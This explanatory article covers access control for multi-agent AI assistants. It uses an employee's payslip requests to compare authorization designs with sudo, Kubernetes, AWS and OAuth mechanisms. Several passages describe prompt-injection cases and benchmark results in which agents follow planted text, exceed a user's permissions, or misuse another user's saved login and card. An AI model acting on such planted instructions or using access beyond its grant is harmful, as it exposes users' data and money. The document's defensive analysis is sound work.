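Design B is easier to mistake for a secure system. The login service verifies Ana and supplies her true role, but each specialist then calls the company's systems with its own service account, as in the AWS walkthrough. The finance system checks the finance agent's permissions, not Ana's, so she gets all eight. Across the three specialists, she gets 6 + 8 + 6 = 20 permissions. Using verified roles to limit which specialists each person may open would not reduce Ana's total, since she needs all three. A contractor who only needs to open IT tickets would still get six permissions,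 five too many.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls this kind of filter a capability gate. It determines which tools an agent has, but not whether a call with particular values should run. Mellafe Zuvic audited specific versions of the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex (another agent toolkit), and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All of them limit the available tools, but none, by default, checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses whatever the policy doesn't cover. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's normal route ran a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. A separate check refused the identical call because the account wasn't on the merchant's verified list. Developers who build Ana's assistant with such a toolkit therefore have to add the check themselves or make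 sure the finance system does it.

In designs A and B, the only other barrier is that the model may refuse. Mellafe Zuvic reports a companion benchmark of 27 models in which planted text presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. Cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average and flagship models in 19%. Individual rates ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. These attacks came from planted text, so the figures are only a rough guide to how models respond to a user like Ana. Still, a company on design B that moves to a cheaper model may be weakening its access control without knowing it.

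Design C ties every call to the person who logged in. The HR specialist's model can write calls to all six HR functions, but the code looks up Ana's permissions each time and runs only the calls she is allowed to make. Across all three specialists, she can use five permissions, the same ones she would have without an assistant.

Design D also limits each call to the specialist's area of work. In an HR request, Ana and the HR specialist share two permissions, reading her own payslip and requesting leave. If the system limits this request to reading last month's payslip, only that permission remains. The same rule applies to longer chains. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a security model for agents that delegate to one another, limits the authority at the end of a chain to the intersection of the scopes at every link, and describes this as an established constraint. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a scope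 consists of permitted resources, action types and data classes, plus a list of forbidden combinations of actions. When one agent delegates to another, the three permitted sets intersect and the forbidden lists merge, so delegation can't remove a restriction.

Under Design D, Ana can still use all five permissions by making several requests. The design helps when a request goes wrong. Suppose a document that she asks the HR specialist to read contains hidden text, which gets the specialist to recruit the finance specialist and file an expense claim. Design C would allow the claim because Ana may file claims. Design D would refuse it because the chain passes through the HR specialist, which has no permission to file claims.

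### Whose payslip

The count of five is correct only if the code limits Ana to her own payslips and expense claims. If it checks only that she may use a function, the model can pass that function any employee number. She then has at least seven permissions, because she can read everyone's payslips and expense claims, one employee at a time. Even if she were granted only the payslip action, she could still read every payslip.

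The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to demonstrate this fault. Its tool for fetching a medical history took the patient's number as an argument, which the model filled in. A user logged in as one patient asked for another's history and received it. Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system prompt that restricted the assistant to the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. However, an instruction hidden in a web file that the user submitted got past this restriction. Quarkslab then changed the tool to compare the requested number with the user's login session, and the hidden instruction failed even with the original prompt restored.

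The demonstration used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. A current model might have resisted the hidden instruction, but the corrected tool rejects the request whichever model calls it.

Quarkslab also shows a shorter fix, in which the tool reads the patient number from the session instead of taking it as an argument. OpenAI's tool for looking up a user's age works the same way, and this design suits Ana, who only needs her own payslip. A payroll clerk has to specify an employee, so the clerk's tool needs an argument. The model can then choose which record to request, provided that code looks up the record's owner in the database and gets the caller's identity from the session. If the owner and caller differ, the call requires permission to read anyone's payslip.

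### Why no prompt enlarges the set

Under designs C and D, this limit holds for every possible prompt, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. Let m be everything in the conversation, including Ana's messages, the router's summary and the text of any document. Let c(m) be the permission needed for the call that the model writes after reading m. Design C runs the call only if

c(m) ∈ P(u),

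where u is the user from the login session and P comes from the company's policy store. Neither u nor P depends on m. Ana's wording can change which of her permissions the model tries to use, or cause a refusal, but every call that runs lies within P(u).

Under design D, the condition is

c(m) ∈ P(u) ∩ K(s(m)) ∩ G(m).

The text has some influence on access here, because the router reads m to choose the specialist s, and a model may have drafted the grant G from the request. A manipulated router or an overly broad grant can therefore remove the extra protection of design D. But the intersection can't contain anything outside P(u), so Ana gets at most the five permissions of design C.

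The argument holds only if every access passes through the check and the prompt cannot alter u or P. Mellafe Zuvic applies the second condition strictly, allowing no model output into the policy at any stage, even when the company writes the policy long before the conversation. Otherwise, text that misleads the model about a call could also mislead it about the rule for that call.

The permission to grant access to applications, one of the 20, needs particular care because using it changes P. Ana doesn't have it, but some colleagues in IT do. If planted text makes the assistant use that permission during a colleague's session, the call can enlarge Ana's set and still pass every check. Costello's ServiceNow tests, in which an agent gave a user the administrator role, are a similar case. The formula doesn't prevent this because it limits a session by the permissions of the person logged in,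 whoever wrote the text that the model reads. A company could require a second person to approve such grants outside the chat.

### Reads that avoid the check

Specialists also receive information from shared memory, document searches and stored answers, without a checked tool call. If these sources contain other people's data, Ana can see it without exceeding her five permissions.

Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, tested a shared memory in which an assistant had stored 763 logins for 99 simulated users. For 84.7% of the apps a task required, the five notes the search returned included another user's login. The agents seldom used these logins. DeepSeek's model used them in 0 of 60 runs with one wording of the notes and in 3 of 60 with another.

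A harsher test produced far more misuse. The team removed the user's login for one app and presented another person's login as the user's. Seven models then used the wrong login in 80 to 94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%, although nobody was attacking the system. In one run, the agent bought earbuds with a stranger's saved card, and the benchmark marked the task as a success.

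Naming the owner in each note reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs, but a note with the wrong owner brought much of it back. Only a separate memory for each user removed the exposure. A permission check in the app would not have caught these errors, because the model chose a valid login from memory and the app would have checked that account's permissions. Design C therefore needs code to attach the session's identity to each call, and the company should keep passwords out of anything a model reads.

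A memory service can identify a caller correctly and still fail to use that identity when deciding what the caller may read. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a memory service in live use. Its gateway correctly identified the agent making each request, but when an agent asked for a memory by its ID number, the code checked only that the agent belonged to the right customer organisation. A support agent could therefore have read notes restricted to the same organisation's finance agents. The operator corrected the fault during the study.

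Privacy instructions are a poor substitute for separating people's data. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which models summarising meetings among several parties leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, despite explicit privacy instructions. It attributes such leaks partly to training, since most models learn from single-user conversations and don't track who may see what.

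Document search has a similar weakness. Before a specialist answers a question about company policy, software typically searches the company's files and adds the best matches to the prompt. Developers can apply permissions during the search or filter the results afterwards. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting such systems, cites one study in which filtering afterwards still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of base queries, and others in which checks inside the database eliminated leaks between customers. Documents still leak when their labels are wrong or when software has to infer permissions from ordinary language. A salary spreadsheet labelled as a general HR document would reach Ana even if the database applied its rules perfectly.

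Stored answers can avoid the check completely. To save money, some systems keep a cache of earlier answers and reuse one when a new question is similar enough. If Ana's colleague asks for last month's payslip, the cache might return the answer it gave Ana, with no specialist or tool call involved. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) studies the reverse danger, in which an attacker plants an answer for other users to receive. Its direct remedy works for both. The cache stores a user u_i with each question k_i, and reuses an answer for user u and question k only if

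u_i = u and sim(k, k_i) ≥ τ,

where sim measures how alike two questions are and τ is the threshold for reuse. Separating users in this way means fewer reused answers, so the system runs the model more often, which raises costs and delays. A company could reduce that loss by sharing only answers that contain no personal data, such as the dates of public holidays.

### Harm within the caller's permissions

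Ana can also do harm with the permissions she has. She is allowed to file expense claims, so designs C and D let her file one for a train journey she never took. An outsider can also use her permissions through text that her assistant reads. Dantuluri and Sundi write of that situation, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Neither case bypasses RBAC, because the company gave Ana the permission that was used.

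Siu and colleagues explain why a permission check can't detect such misuse. They consider an agent's action secure only if the agent pursues an objective the user authorised, the action serves that objective, the instructions come from authenticated sources, and information flows respect permissions. The check in design C mostly covers the last condition. Judging the others requires knowing which text caused the action and what the user wanted, and the paper treats perfect knowledge of these as a theoretical ideal. In its example, the same instruction to delete a file can be routine cleanup or sabotage, depending on who gave it and why.

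Code can still prevent some harmful uses without judging anyone's intentions. *Bounded Agents* describes forbidden combinations, with which a company could let an agent read staff records and send email, but not both in the same chain. This depends on how well the company categorizes actions, and broad categories may miss a harmful combination or block a useful one. *Agent-ZTA* treats a grant as a maximum that the system can reduce while a task is running, so an agent with a valid credential may no longer have all the permissions it was granted.

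To catch a false claim like Ana's invented train journey, the company needs the controls it would use without an assistant, such as requiring receipts and manager approval. Design D keeps those controls effective because the assistant can't approve a claim unless Ana has permission to approve it herself.

### Two failures in ordinary code

The argument for designs C and D also depends on ordinary login and permission code, which can fail without any model being deceived. CVE-2025-12420, a login flaw that AppOmni found in ServiceNow, is an example.

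ServiceNow's Virtual Agent interface lets outside programs, such as a company's chat platform, pass on messages from users. Victor Chen explains on ServiceNow's website that the interface authenticates the outside program and can then link the user to a ServiceNow account through the email address in the request. Linking accounts this way can be reasonable if the program has already logged the user in and nobody else knows the program's secret. But the connections ServiceNow added for AI agents came with the same fixed secret for every customer and required no second proof of identity.

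Anyone with the shared secret and an employee's email address could therefore act as that employee. The permission checks then used the employee's rights, as in design C, but u came from the request itself. Costello showed that an outsider could use an AI agent in this way to create an administrator account.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. Within a week, ServiceNow had replaced the secrets and removed the powerful ready-made agent that Costello had used. Customers who run the software themselves had to install an update. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and includes an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that listed no known exploitation as of January 2026. The Hacker News also reported no evidence of attacks. AppOmni warns that customers' own connections could contain the same weakness, and recommends requiring a second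 proof of identity whenever a system links accounts.

The other case concerns Paperclip, open-source software for running groups of AI agents, called companies. Oasis Security's *Breaking the Paperclip*, by Sagi Layani, describes a missing check, CVE-2026-41679, rated 10, the maximum severity. Only an administrator could create a company directly, but a user with lesser access could import one from a file. An imported company could contain agents that ran commands on the server, so importing gave the user an administrator's power. By default, anyone could sign up and approve their own request for the access that importing required.

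Paperclip fixed this by also requiring administrator rights to import a new company. MITRE's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026), the official record, confirms that version 2026.416.0 contains the fix. The same release closed several other gaps, which all arose because Paperclip let requests without a login through and relied on each function to refuse them. If a developer forgot to add that check, anyone could use the function. Oasis Security sells access management for agents, but its recommendation to refuse requests by default and list the exceptions is sound whatever product a company uses.

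A companion flaw affected developers who ran Paperclip on their own computers. In that mode, the software treated every request from the computer's local address as coming from the administrator. SecurityWeek's *Critical Paperclip Flaw Allowed Admin Access, Code Execution* reports that a hostile website open in the developer's browser could send such requests. Paperclip now rejects local requests with an unexpected host name, and NVD's *CVE-2026-77087* (2026) lists versions before 0.3.1 as vulnerable. Ana's company would make a similar mistake if its payslip service trusted every request from the server that hosts the assistant, because the service could then identify the machine that sent the request but not the employee who asked for the payslip.

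## How conventional systems let one identity act as another

ServiceNow's login flaw let an outsider act as an employee, but people also have good reasons to act as someone else. An administrator may need to restart a program that runs under another account, and a company that monitors cloud costs may need to read its customers' bills. Operating systems, databases and cloud platforms support this, with rules about who may switch identities and what they may do afterwards.

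### Switching accounts in Unix and PostgreSQL

On Unix-like computers, a user runs a command as another account by typing "sudo" in front of it. According to the policy manual for Sudo, the program normally asks for the user's own password, not the password of the account they want to use, so nobody has to share the administrator's password. It then looks for a rule that an administrator has written in the form "who where = (as_whom) what". One of the manual's examples is

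dgb boulder = (operator) /bin/ls, /bin/kill, /usr/bin/lprm

A sudo rule can let the user dgb run three commands as the account "operator" on the machine boulder. A rule can also have a start and end date. By default, sudo logs both successful and failed attempts, and emails the administrator when a user not listed in the policy tries to run a command.

A loose rule can still grant too much access. The manual warns about one that lets operators display any log file whose name begins with /var/log/messages. The rule ends in a wildcard, which also matches spaces, so an operator can add a second file to the command, such as the protected file that holds the system's password data. A payslip function that accepts any employee number has the same fault.

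The PostgreSQL database lets a user change roles after logging in. In an example from *SET_ROLE*, a user logs in as peter and switches to paul. The database then records peter as the session user and paul as the current user, and checks most later commands against paul's permissions. The switch works only if peter is a member of paul's role with an option that allows switching, either directly or through a chain of such memberships. The database checks any further switch against peter's memberships, not paul's, so even if paul is a superuser, peter doesn't gain a superuser's freedom to switch to any role.

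Switching roles can also reduce a user's permissions. A PostgreSQL user may automatically have the permissions of every role they belong to, and switching to one of those roles temporarily drops the rest.

### A separate permission to impersonate

Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines, has the feature that looks most like Ana's prompt. A caller adds a header, a line of text sent with the request, that names the user they want to be. The header proves nothing, and Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* describes what the server does with it:

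1. The server authenticates the caller from the caller's own credentials.
2. It checks that the caller has permission to impersonate the named user.
3. It replaces the caller's identity with the named user's.
4. It decides whether the named user may carry out the request.

In the documentation's example, a user called clark can't take a machine out of service, but succeeds when he repeats the command as "superman" and as a member of an administrators' group. The server would refuse the second command from a user without permission to impersonate.

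This permission used to let anyone who could impersonate Jane do everything Jane could. Constrained impersonation, a beta feature that is on by default in version 1.36, requires one permission for the identity and another for the action, so an administrator can let a program act as Jane only to list the applications running in one area. This resembles design D from the payslip example, because Jane must be allowed to take the action and the program must be allowed to take it in her name. However, if the new check fails, the server falls back on the older permission, so an administrator has to remove old grants for the limit to work. The audit log records both the caller and the impersonated user.

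### Lending a role to an outside company

In AWS, a role is an identity with its own permissions that others can take on. A program does this by calling the AssumeRole function, which returns temporary credentials. The role's trust policy lists who may assume the role.

AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes a hypothetical company, Example Corp, that monitors costs for many customers. Each customer creates a role and lets Example Corp assume it. Role names aren't secret, so a dishonest customer could give Example Corp the name of another customer's role and receive that customer's data. Example Corp would be a confused deputy, because AWS would check only whether Example Corp was allowed to use the role.

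The remedy is an external ID. Example Corp creates a unique value for each customer, say 12345 for the honest customer and 67890 for the dishonest one, and the honest customer adds 12345 to the role's trust policy. If the dishonest customer asks Example Corp to use that role, Example Corp sends 67890 and AWS refuses. AWS also tells companies like Example Corp to try to assume each new role without the correct ID, and not to store the role's name if the attempt succeeds.

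A finance specialist that serves every employee through one service account is in the same position as Example Corp. The external ID works because customers can't choose the value that Example Corp sends, just as Ana can't choose an employee number that comes from her login.

### Impersonation and delegation in OAuth

OAuth is a family of standards that lets a program use a service on a person's behalf without having their password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another that suits the next service. It distinguishes two legitimate results, impersonation and delegation. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the service that receives it can't distinguish the program from the user. In delegation, the token identifies both the user and the program acting for them.

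Suppose the HR specialist trades Ana's login token for one that the payslip system accepts. If the new token is an impersonation token, its subject claim, "sub", names Ana. A delegation token also has an "act" claim that names the specialist as the actor. To request delegation, the specialist must send its own token along with Ana's. Ana's token may contain a "may_act" claim that names the specialist as allowed to act for her, and the token server can check this claim before issuing the new token.

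Either token can restrict access to a target service, a set of operations and a short period. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts 60 seconds. Short lifetimes are useful because cancelling Ana's login token may leave the new token working, as the standard doesn't link the two. The standard also warns against exchanging tokens for programs that haven't been authenticated, since anyone who stole a token could then exchange it for others.

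With delegation, the payslip system can apply separate limits to Ana and the specialist, and can log which program acted for her. With impersonation, it can identify only Ana, so any tighter limit on the specialist has to be in the token itself.

Delegation can involve several programs, with each earlier actor's claim nested inside the next. Under the standard, a service must base its decision on the token's main claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. If the router passes a request to the HR specialist, the token can record the router without reducing the specialist's access. *Bounded Agents*, published in 2026 by independent researcher Xabier Muruaga, criticizes token exchange for this and argues that each step should narrow the authority, not just record who passed it on. A company can issue narrower tokens at each step, but the standard doesn't require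 it.

The standard also lets companies describe agents differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for naming agents and other programs that act for users, because existing specifications don't define one consistently. It is an individual proposal, and the April version expired on 1 November 2026.

### What an "act as" prompt leaves out

The table compares these mechanisms with a prompt in a system where each specialist has its own service account.

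| Mechanism | Whose identity the system checks | Who grants the right to switch | What limits the new identity | What the system records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sudo | The user's, normally by password | An administrator, in the policy | The accounts, machines and commands in the rule | Every attempt, by default |
| PostgreSQL SET ROLE | The user's, at login | Whoever grants membership with the switching option | The chosen role's permissions | Both names during the session; successful commands only if logging is on |
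| Kubernetes impersonation | The caller's | An administrator, through a separate permission | The named user's permissions and, optionally, a list of actions | Both names |
| AWS AssumeRole | The calling program's | The role's owner, in the trust policy | The role's permissions, an expiry time and any external ID | The call, in AWS's audit log |
| OAuth token exchange | The user's, through a token, and normally the program's | The token server's policy, sometimes using may_act | Target service, scope and lifetime | Both names in a delegation token; the user's alone in an impersonation token |
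| "Act as" prompt | Ana's, at login | Nobody | The specialist's service account | The handoff; the finance system's log may show only the service account |

The main difference is that sudo and Kubernetes use code to read the requested name and check for a grant, while Ana's prompt goes to a model. The model has no list of the people who may act as the payroll manager, and it may not need one to choose a specialist. Her use of ordinary text matters less, because a sudo command is also typed text and a Kubernetes header is just as easy to write as a claim in a chat.

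The login establishes who Ana is, but that helps little if the system stops using her identity afterwards. "The payroll manager" in her prompt may not match any account or role, whereas sudo and PostgreSQL need a name that the system's rules recognise. No administrator has authorised her to switch identities. Nothing limits the new identity to one task or gives it an expiry time, so the specialist may keep treating her as the payroll manager for the rest of the conversation. Because the finance system receives the agent's credential, its log may not connect the action with Ana.

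A developer could supply the missing parts. The model could turn "act as a payroll clerk" into a call to a role-switching function, and the function's code could check whether Ana holds that role, set an expiry time for the switch and log both identities. Ana's sentence would then switch her role only if she had the right to make the switch.

### Sessions and separation of duty

In the role-based access control (RBAC) model of Sandhu and colleagues, a session can activate only roles that its user already holds. Suppose Ana covers for a payroll clerk on Fridays, so an administrator has given her the payroll role as well as her sales role. If she leaves the payroll role inactive for the rest of the week, an assistant working within her session can't change anyone's bank details on those days, even if a document contains hidden instructions to do so.

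Some organisations arrange roles in a hierarchy, in which senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones. Sandhu (1998) points out in *Role Activation Hierarchies* that a member of a senior role can also activate the junior roles beneath it. A payroll manager can therefore do routine work as a clerk and activate the manager's role only when approving something.

A user who holds two roles isn't always allowed to use them together. Under separation of duty, a company splits a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. It may forbid anyone to hold both the role for ordering goods and the role for paying for them. A weaker version lets a person hold both roles but not activate them in the same session. That alone wouldn't stop Ana from filing an expense claim in one session and approving it in the next, so the finance system should also compare the claimant with the approver.

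Shared service accounts can make this comparison fail. The finance specialist's eight permissions include both filing and approving claims. If the finance system always records the specialist as the user, the claimant and approver have the same name on every claim. The company must then either block approvals through the assistant or exempt the specialist from the rule, and the exemption would let Ana approve her own claim.

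Two design principles in Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) explain why these mechanisms check so much. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder add that this requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of saving time by remembering an earlier decision. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job needs.

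According to its manual (Sudo, 2025), sudo by default lets a user who has entered a password run further commands for five minutes without entering it again, but it still checks its rules for each command. An assistant that checks Ana's login once and then makes every call through a service account is much looser, because it treats that login as permission for whatever the specialists do next.

### Does RBAC still suit agents?

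People who work on agent security disagree about whether RBAC can control software that chooses its own steps. Several of the most public participants in this debate sell products meant to address the problem.

*AI agents are about to make access control obsolete*, a TechRadar article by the co-founder and chief technology officer of the security vendor Token Security, argues that controlling an agent's access is not enough and that companies should also govern its intent. In the article's main example, a retailer gives an assistant access to activity logs, support tickets and purchase histories but not to personal details. When asked which customers are likely to cancel, the assistant combines these sources and produces a list of specific people without breaking any access rule.

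Auth0, which sells access-control software, raises a more practical objection in *Access Control in the Era of AI Agents*. It says an agent's role can change from moment to moment, for example when a request that starts by reading data turns into one that writes code. Frequent role changes fill the logs, and teams may avoid them by giving the agent one overly broad role.

The opposing argument is that RBAC's rules still work, but companies apply them to the wrong subject. The definition of a session makes the mistake easy to see. When the finance specialist uses its own account, the session belongs to the specialist, and its active roles satisfy

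roles(s) ⊆ { r : (finance specialist, r) ∈ UA }.

The system follows this rule perfectly and still shows Ana everybody's claims, because the session should belong to Ana.

Ana's case supports this argument against Auth0's objection. If she views her claims and then files another, the assistant moves from reading to writing, but her role allows both. If the model's plan then includes approving the claim, the system should refuse, without any change of role. The oversized role appears only when the company assigns roles to the specialist, which then needs enough access to serve everyone from Ana to the finance director. Auth0's own recommendation, that a policy outside the model decide every call, is compatible with this view.

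The "wrong subject" argument works less well for the retail example. Ana is allowed to read her payslip and open an IT ticket. Hidden text in a document could make her assistant copy her salary into a ticket, which IT staff can then read. Both calls use Ana's permissions, and RBAC checks each one separately. The weakness isn't new, since employees could always combine information in ways their employer didn't intend, but an agent can do it quickly and without the user noticing. The title of the TechRadar article still overstates the problem, because without RBAC the same hidden text could expose everyone's payslips.

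*Bounded Agents* tests forbidden combinations as one way to cover the gap, using a system that records the agent's earlier actions. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the results wouldn't depend on how well a model resists manipulation. In tests from AgentDojo, attempts to send data out succeeded 75 to 100% of the time without the system and never with it. A further check, which compares each action with a task description fixed at the start of the session, reduced destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. Muruaga tested his own design, and the rule on combinations covers only those the company has listed, so it wouldn't protect a company that hadn't thought of the payslip and the ticket from that attack.

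A third position is that an agent should have less authority than its user. Michael Scott, chief information security officer of Immuta, which sells data-access software, argues this in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He wants companies to treat agents as lower-trust identities, because an agent may use access in ways its user wouldn't think of. When one agent passes work to another, he says, the second should receive only what that task needs.

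For Ana, the benefit is modest because her five permissions don't allow much damage. It is much larger for a payroll manager, who may be able to change the bank account that receives anyone's salary. If the manager asks the assistant to summarise last month's payments, the assistant doesn't need that permission and wouldn't have it, so hidden text in a payment record couldn't make it redirect a salary.

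RBAC sessions partly support Scott's view, since a user can leave some roles inactive. But Ana's five permissions all come from one role, so she can't use a session to give the assistant only the payslip permission. According to the NIST guide *Role Based Access Control*, roles in an organisation are relatively stable, which makes access easier to manage. Creating a role for each task, which may last only a few seconds, would lose that advantage, so the company needs a narrower limit within Ana's role, such as a token's scope or Kubernetes' list of permitted actions.

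Tighter limits also stop some legitimate work. In *Bounded Agents*, the agents' task completion rate with the extra checks on was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 points lower in the other, across 949 pairs of tasks and attacks.

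## Enforcing permissions outside the model

A company can tightly restrict Ana's assistant without creating a new role for every task. The models still choose the specialist and write the tool call, but ordinary code controls what the call can access. Her request for last month's payslip shows where each piece of that code belongs.

### From login to handoff

Ana logs in before any model runs. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) recommends a phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey, a cryptographic key that replaces the password. Ana approves the access that the assistant requests, and the login service issues the assistant a token. To collect it, the assistant must prove its own identity, and Kasselman and colleagues rule out fixed, long-lived secrets as proof. ServiceNow's login flaw involved such a secret. Merely claiming to be Ana doesn't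 work, because nothing typed into the chat produces a token.

The assistant's code keeps the token outside the conversation, for example in the run context. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the model must have no access to the agent's credentials or to those for its tools. A hidden instruction then can't make the model reveal a password, and the model can't use a stranger's login by mistake. The model may still see Ana's name so that it can greet her. If she writes that she is the payroll manager, the model may treat this as true, but the tools take her identity from the token.

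Code then builds the router's list of specialists from the caller's record. Ana still needs all three, but a contractor can no longer reach the finance specialist and extract its instructions. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a related limit on a six-agent system, giving each agent only the tools its job required. They report that this eliminated every route by which one agent could gain another's privileges.

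The handoff is a structured record, and code fills in every field that affects access.

| Field | Source | Content for this request |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Login token | Ana's ID |
| Sender and recipient | The program that runs the agents | Router; HR specialist |
| Task | The router's model, choosing from a fixed list | Read payslip |
| Limits | Company policy for that task | Ana's own record, last month, read only, ten minutes |
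| Message | Ana | Her own words, labelled as the user's text |

The router's model can't make Ana a payroll manager because its output has no field for a role. It could choose the wrong task, but the resulting limits can't exceed her permissions. If her message contains a false job title, the specialist's model may treat it as true and try to fetch a colleague's payslip, but the limits stay the same because the code that set them doesn't use the message.

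The sending program can also sign the record. In Paul and Nandy's tests, signed messages with a verifiable record of origin reduced successful attacks from one agent on another by 91%. A signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it in transit, but the contents may still be false. The record's accuracy therefore depends on the table's sources.

A token service exchanges Ana's login token, which covers all five of her permissions, for one that names both her and the HR specialist and covers only the two permissions they share. The specialist receives only the new token. The payslip tool then exchanges that token for one that allows a single read of one payslip and expires after a minute. If hidden text makes the HR specialist call a finance specialist, the finance specialist can do nothing, as in design D.

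Narrow tokens also need a fixed destination. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets rules for this in MCP, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A program that requests a token must name the server it is for, and each server must reject tokens meant for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server from passing the token it received to another system. These rules stop a compromised payslip server from using Ana's token at the finance system.

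A tool may consist of several small services that call one another. For these, Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens, which fix the details of a single operation, such as the amount of a payment. An attacker who finds one in a log file can't use it to make a larger payment.

### At the tool call

When the HR specialist's model calls the payslip function, the call goes to the policy enforcement point, the code that allows or refuses every tool call. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should decide access at the time of each call, for reads as well as writes, because a broad grant at the start of a session can't account for values that a model chooses later. The code checks that the token is genuine and current, that it allows this function, and that the employee number and month in the call match its limits. If the model is misled into requesting a colleague's payslip,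 the code refuses the call.

Surapani and colleagues describe deciding whether to allow a call by combining a record of who passed authority to whom with a record of where the text that prompted the call came from. An email server appears in both records, since an agent needs permission to read the inbox, which may contain hostile instructions. A company that keeps both records can refuse a payment because a stranger's email prompted it, even if the user has the right to pay.

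The enforcement point protects only the calls that pass through it, so *Bounded Agents* puts it in a gateway between the agents and every system they use. If the HR specialist also had a direct connection to the payroll database, a prompt could lead the specialist to bypass the gateway. The gateway refuses a call whenever information is missing or unclear.

The payroll system then looks up who owns the payslip and compares the owner with the user named in the token. Kasselman and colleagues require the receiving system to use the identities of both the user and the agent in its decision. This second check catches calls that reach payroll by another route or that a faulty gateway rule let through. It also prevents the mistake in design B, where the finance system checked only the finance agent's account.

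Finally, the system logs the decision. Kasselman and colleagues want each entry to record at least the agent, the user it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time, plus an identifier that links related entries. They also want the log to include the risk information that affected the decision and any later withdrawal of access. Ana's entry should name both the router and the HR specialist. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) say in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that current systems often log isolated events and don't consistently record delegation.

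A log helps an investigator distinguish Ana's own request from one that a document prompted, though it doesn't block forbidden calls. In *Bounded Agents*, the gateway refuses an action if it can't reach the log. Each entry contains a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry, so the hashes no longer match if someone changes or removes an entry in the middle. Someone could still delete the most recent entries unnoticed, so the company also needs to store the latest hash somewhere else.

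### Frameworks with no built-in limits

Developers have to add most of these checks themselves. In *Delegation Without Trust* (August 2026), Dantuluri and Sundi examined whether agents built on four common foundations could exceed their delegated authority if an attacker controlled everything the model writes.

They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, injected text that wins an agent extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with more access than its task needs. From these they derived eight requirements:

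- every agent's authority traces back to a person's grant;
- authority only narrows at each hop;
- a token works only for the agent that holds it;
- credentials expire quickly;
- keys change automatically;
- withdrawing access takes effect promptly;
- a tamper-evident log covers every privileged action;
- code outside the model makes the access decisions.

| Foundation | Method | Requirements met by default |
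|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | None |
| MCP authorisation, July 2026 version | Read the specification | Short-lived credentials in full; five others in part |

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are toolkits for building agents, and none is presented as an authorisation system. A company can build Ana's assistant securely on any of them, but connecting the tools does not by itself limit what a misled agent can call. The LangGraph result agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit, so it is more credible than a single vendor's finding.

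MCP did better because its rules tie each token to one server, which checks the token outside the model. However, MCP doesn't require authority to narrow when one agent delegates to another. Its partial ratings on key rotation, withdrawal of access and logging are less certain because another table in the same paper rates it differently on all three.

MCP also lets server operators decide whether to require authorisation, and its authorisation rules cover only connections over HTTP. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one login flaw in each. A company that adds an outside MCP server to Ana's assistant can't assume that the server follows the specification.

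### The broker

Dantuluri and Sundi then wrote a broker, in about 160 lines of Python, that issues the agents' tokens and checks their calls. Each agent first proves its identity with a cryptographic credential. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token that has narrower permissions, is short-lived and is usable only by the receiving agent. The token carries a list of restrictions and a code computed with the broker's secret key. The broker can add restrictions for the next agent, but an agent that removes one invalidates the code. Withdrawing a token also cancels every token derived from it.

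The researchers compared the broker with a runtime of their own, in which every agent shared one powerful token and the model decided which actions were allowed. All four threats succeeded against that runtime and none against the broker. The researchers also generated 2,000 random delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, each pairing a tool with a resource. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 with the shared token and an average of 1.5 with the broker.

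The size of that drop depends on the environment, as Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge. With 20 possible actions, the shared token would have reached all 20. Their more useful finding is that the sub-agent's reach under the broker matched its assigned task and wouldn't grow as the company's systems did. The rule of narrowing predicts this, so the test mainly confirms that their code follows the rule.

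The broker accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. Any sound signature scheme should give that result, since a valid code is practically impossible to guess, but the test could have exposed a programming error. The broker also resisted 11 attacks that the researchers designed against it, including attempts to remove a restriction and to delegate a token the agent didn't hold. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity credential, so protection against token theft depends on how well those credentials are protected.

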